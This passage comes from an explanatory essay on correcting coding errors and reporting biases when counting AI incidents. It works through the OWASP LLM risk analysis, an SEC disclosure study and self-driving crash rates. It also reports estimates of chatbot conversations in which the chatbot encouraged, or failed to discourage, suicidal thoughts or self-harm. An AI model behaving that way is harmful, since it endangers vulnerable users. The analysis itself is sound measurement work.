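The formula works only if coders do better than chance. If sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, coders assign members and non-members to the category at the same rate, so the observed share contains no information about the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the sum approaches 1.

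The correction also needs accurate error rates, which are hard to get. Suppose the team estimated specificity from 200 incidents that weren't fraud, and the coders correctly coded 190 as not fraud. The true specificity could easily be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98. At 0.92, the corrected share of fraud is 1.0%, and at 0.98 it is 8.7% (author's calculation). The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is almost too imprecise to use.

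Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval includes zero and extends to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity in only 32 uninfected people.

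Analysts can also disagree about which error rates to use. Two reanalyses of an early coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, put the infected share at 0.27% to 3.21% and at 0% to 2.1%, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*.

The most dangerous assumption for a trend is that the error rates stay the same. If they change, an outdated correction can be worse than none. In the fraud example, suppose specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 but the team keeps correcting with the old value. The observed share of 13.5% becomes a corrected share of 11.3%. Fraud hasn't risen, but the uncorrected series would show it rising by 54% and the corrected series by 127% (author's calculation).

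Error rates can differ between groups as well as between years. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of scientific reviews made similar points. The test set had no pairs in which humans wrote both reviews, so the researchers assumed that the error rates measured on other pairs also applied to these, which they called plausible but untested. Using a model's error rates on chatbot incidents to correct counts of self-driving car incidents would require the same kind of assumption.

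The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the observed share of fraud were 3%, for example, it would give −2.7%. Coders with a specificity of 0.95 would label about 5% of incidents as fraud by mistake alone, so a negative result means that the estimated specificity either is wrong or doesn't apply to these incidents. A count of zero is less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that missed most defects in AI agents' conversations, and points out that when such a judge reports no defects, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without human checks.

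Two methods reduce the dependence on borrowed error rates. In the first, people code a random sample of the current data. Suppose a model codes 13.5% of all incidents as fraud. In the sample, the model codes 13% as fraud and people code 5%. The simplest estimate adds the difference between the model's two figures to the human figure, giving 5.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version that adjusts how much weight that difference gets. The method works even if the model's errors have changed, but it needs a new human-coded sample each time.

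The other method, for rare categories, is to screen first. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, estimated how many of 5,018,079 Texas crash reports mention a pregnancy. A keyword search found 6,840 candidates, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. They applied the correction only to the candidates, most of which were real cases, so a small error in specificity could change the count only slightly. They then had the model read 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many cases the keyword search had missed. Their final estimate was 5,467, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The maintainers of an AI incident database could do the same for a category such as AI systems pursuing their own goals.

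### The OWASP analysis of 6,639 incidents

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* is one of the most ambitious attempts to correct AI incident counts. The OWASP list of risks for language-model applications relies mainly on an expert vote. Lambros and Wilson, two leaders of the OWASP project, compared that vote with 6,639 incidents, of which 6,297 came from software vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models voted on which of 20 risks each incident belonged to.

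A reviewer coded 1,200 incidents by hand as a reference for checking the models' codes. Precision, the share of incidents the models put in a category that belonged there, ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the numerical form in which AI systems store text. The models often put incidents of data tampering in that category. They also had trouble separating attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions from attacks that override them, partly because attackers often do both.

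The correction adjusts each count roughly as follows:

true count ≈ observed count × precision ÷ sensitivity

If 100 incidents carry a label, half of them wrongly (a precision of 0.5), and the models find only a quarter of the true cases (a sensitivity of 0.25), the corrected count is 100 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 200. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian model, which treats precision and sensitivity as ranges of plausible values instead of fixed numbers. They used it to generate 16,000 plausible sets of incident rates, from which they calculated a range of ranks for each risk. For a risk with few hand-checked labels, that range can cover more than ten places.

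Their explanation of the correction isn't always consistent. In one passage, they write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. But if only 13 of every 100 labels are right, correcting for precision can only lower the count, so any increase has to come from adding missed cases.

The corrected ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which includes chance-level agreement. Prompt injection ranked first in the expert vote but twelfth by incidents, while misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote but second by incidents.

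The two rankings can differ and both be accurate, because one counts past incidents and the other reflects experts' judgement of future danger. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend actively against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and become public. The experts may also be right to worry about new threats that haven't yet caused many recorded incidents.

The correction also left several problems that no formula could fix, the most basic being that some categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is both misinformation and a use of AI as a weapon, and under the list's definitions it may also be a way around safety filters through video. Precision is well defined only if each incident has one correct label. The reviewer's first, blind label differed from the models' consensus for about three-quarters of the 1,200 incidents, and the final label still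 differed for 553 of them.

About 38% of the hand-coded incidents were out of scope, such as those involving biased hiring tools with no language model. Lambros and Wilson write that the classifier behind the ranking never used the "out of scope" label, but elsewhere they report that the models' consensus gave 2,394 incidents that label. If the classifier never used it, correcting for precision can remove some of the misclassified incidents from each category, but no correction can recover a category that the classifier never assigns.

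The AI-harm incidents had no precision measurements, so the model started from an assumed average precision of 50%. For 16 of the 20 risks, it also assumed that the classifier finds only about 1% of true AI-harm cases, which can multiply a count a hundredfold. Misinformation's second place relies heavily on these incidents, so it depends partly on these assumptions.

Finally, the answer key came from one person, who was also the project's author. Lambros and Wilson call this the central limitation. They tested whether better models would change the ranking, and none did. But three of the four "frontier" models in that test were the original voters, and all four date from 2024 or 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger classifier would find.

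Their combined ranking gave the expert vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data only a quarter, which seems sensible. They also grouped the risks into tiers and didn't rank the four lowest, because the data couldn't separate them.

Precision changes with how common a category is, even when the coders are the same. In the fraud example, precision is 46% when fraud makes up 5% of incidents and 64% when it makes up 10%. A precision figure from one year or database therefore can't safely be used to correct counts from another.

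### How the level of detail changes a finding

Even with accurate codes, an analyst can get very different results by using broader or narrower categories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. US law requires companies listed with the Securities and Exchange Commission to describe risks that matter to investors. The researchers combined 9,001 incidents from three databases and found 1,901 in which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event.

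They gave each incident and each relevant passage in the filings one of the 24 subdomains in MIT's taxonomy. An incident was "missed" if the company's filings didn't mention that type of risk before the event or in the next report. They then repeated the comparison twice, first using MIT's seven broad domains and then counting any mention of an AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | Social system harms missed | System failures missed |
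|---|---|---|---|
| Same subdomain (24) | 50% | 98% | 33% |
| Same domain (7) | 42% | 58% | 33% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 33% | 20% |

Every row uses the same incidents, filings and codes. Broader categories can only turn misses into matches, so some fall in misses was inevitable, but its size matters. Under the narrow standard, filings almost never disclose social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Under the domain standard, a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers counts as disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem, because MIT puts both under misinformation.

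Allmendinger and colleagues argue for using the 24 subdomains because the seven domains combine harms that companies treat differently, and filings don't contain enough detail for anything finer. Their argument is persuasive if the question is whether a company warned about a particular kind of harm. An investor who only wants to know whether the company mentioned AI harms at all should use the 26% figure. The gap between social harms and system failures appears in every row but shrinks from 65 percentage points to 13, so its direction is much safer to quote than its size.

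Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident and had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a 10% sample, and kappa between the two was 0.88 to 0.90 for risk type. Both models come from the same company, though, so they may make the same mistakes. Opus also reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents, but that figure pools several kinds of label, and 100 incidents provide only about four for each of the 24 subdomains.

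Some of the results depend on tie-break rules in the codebook. A fake political video goes under disinformation (4.1) if a campaign, a state or a named political group made or spread it. A single fake with no identified source goes under false information (3.1). Companies' filings missed 97% of the incidents in 4.1, but no more than 42% of those in 3.1. So if journalists fail to find out who made a video, the incident goes under 3.1, which companies usually disclose, instead of 4.1, which they almost never do.

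The 50% figure also covers only the 1,901 matched incidents, so it doesn't mean that companies failed to disclose the risks behind half of all AI incidents. Misuse by malicious actors makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones. These incidents often couldn't be matched because no company could be identified.

### More harm, more use or more reporting

Even perfect coding counts only what someone wrote down. Rafe and Das's model coded the crash reports almost without error, but in any year the reports mentioned at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers Rafe and Das expected. Police were far more likely to note a pregnancy when the driver was injured. If officers started asking every driver, the count could rise thirtyfold with no change in the number of crashes or in the coding.

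AI incident counts have the same problem, and the use of AI is growing quickly too. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors, which can be written as a product:

recorded harms = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

They applied this approach to conversations in which US users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage either.

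| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Cases those entries stood for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 or more |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share of those conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

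A chart of database entries would show a sixfold increase, but the estimated total harm grew much less, and the estimated chance that a conversation went badly fell by almost half.

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests and three each covered many cases. Two of the last three account for nearly all of the range from about 10,000 to 110,000. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, which is not the number of users a chatbot treated badly. Counting each entry as one incident badly understates the harm, but adding up the cases makes the total depend on how a language model interpreted two reports.

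The estimated improvement is also uncertain. It relies on OpenAI's own figures for how often its models responded well, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbots. They assumed that 40% of responses were acceptable until July 2025 and 92% by the end of the year. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and about a 10% probability that both had grown. In the remaining 32% of cases, at least one of the trends was too flat to classify.

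Data on self-driving cars are much better, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Reported crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated distance driven grew from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is a rough estimate, but it would have to be far off for the crash rate not to have fallen.

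Changes in reporting are harder to measure. Comparing two years cancels out any bias that stays constant, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, but press attention rarely stays constant. If journalists find 10% of cases one year and 15% the next, the count rises by half even if nothing else changes. Dramatic events with English-speaking victims are also much more likely to reach a database than slow harms, such as a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes.

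Duplicates can exaggerate growth too. In the OECD's monitor, entries that matched the self-harm question rose from 8 to 77. After removing duplicates and reports that covered many cases, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later articles about the same event, such as news of a lawsuit, can create new entries and make a few deaths look like many more.

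### Checks before publishing a trend

Before concluding that a category of incident has become more common, the team should have its current coders reclassify a random sample of older incidents, mixed with new ones and with the old codes hidden. The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. Among 200 incidents that don't belong in the category, coders would wrongly include about 10 at the old error rate and 20 at the new one, a difference that could still be due to chance. With 400 such incidents, the counts would be about 20 and 40, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (author's calculation).

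A chart should have a gap wherever the categories, rules, coders or sources changed, and a line should join the two parts only if the team has a comparability ratio for the change. The chart should also mark the most recent period, because if it shows incidents by the date of the harm, its last year will almost always look too low. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date in the database was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days after.

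The team should calculate the trend under each plausible set of error rates and report the range. Suppose the observed share of fraud rises from 8.75% to 12.5%, sensitivity is 0.80, and specificity is somewhere between 0.92 and 0.98 but the same in both years. If specificity is 0.92, the corrected share grows sixfold, from 1.0% to 6.3%. If it is 0.98, the corrected share grows by 56%, from 8.7% to 13.5%. The increase is about five percentage points in both cases (author's calculation). Publishing the change in percentage points is therefore better than claiming that fraud has "doubled" or "tripled".

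If coders often confuse two categories, merging them can give a reliable total even when the separate counts are unreliable. The OWASP list's misinformation and weaponised-abuse categories are good candidates for merging. But merging can also erase a finding, as combining MIT's 3.1 and 4.1 would in a study of what companies disclose. In that case, the team should keep the categories separate and show how the result changes if the disputed incidents move from one to the other.

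The team should decide in advance when the evidence is too thin to report an estimate or a trend. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, so a range from 1,000 to 200,000 would be too wide. Their software doesn't report a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. By that rule, the rise from 2 to 12 entries on self-harm isn't a trend, although they mention it as support for the direction of their estimate. They reached no classification for deepfake scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers don't report how often they try.

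Some harms are also too common or too private for incident reports to measure. For sexual deepfakes, for example, surveying people about whether anyone has made such images of them would be more informative than counting news stories. Database maintainers who decline to give a trend can still publish the incidents and say which missing figure, such as the number of users, would make an estimate possible.
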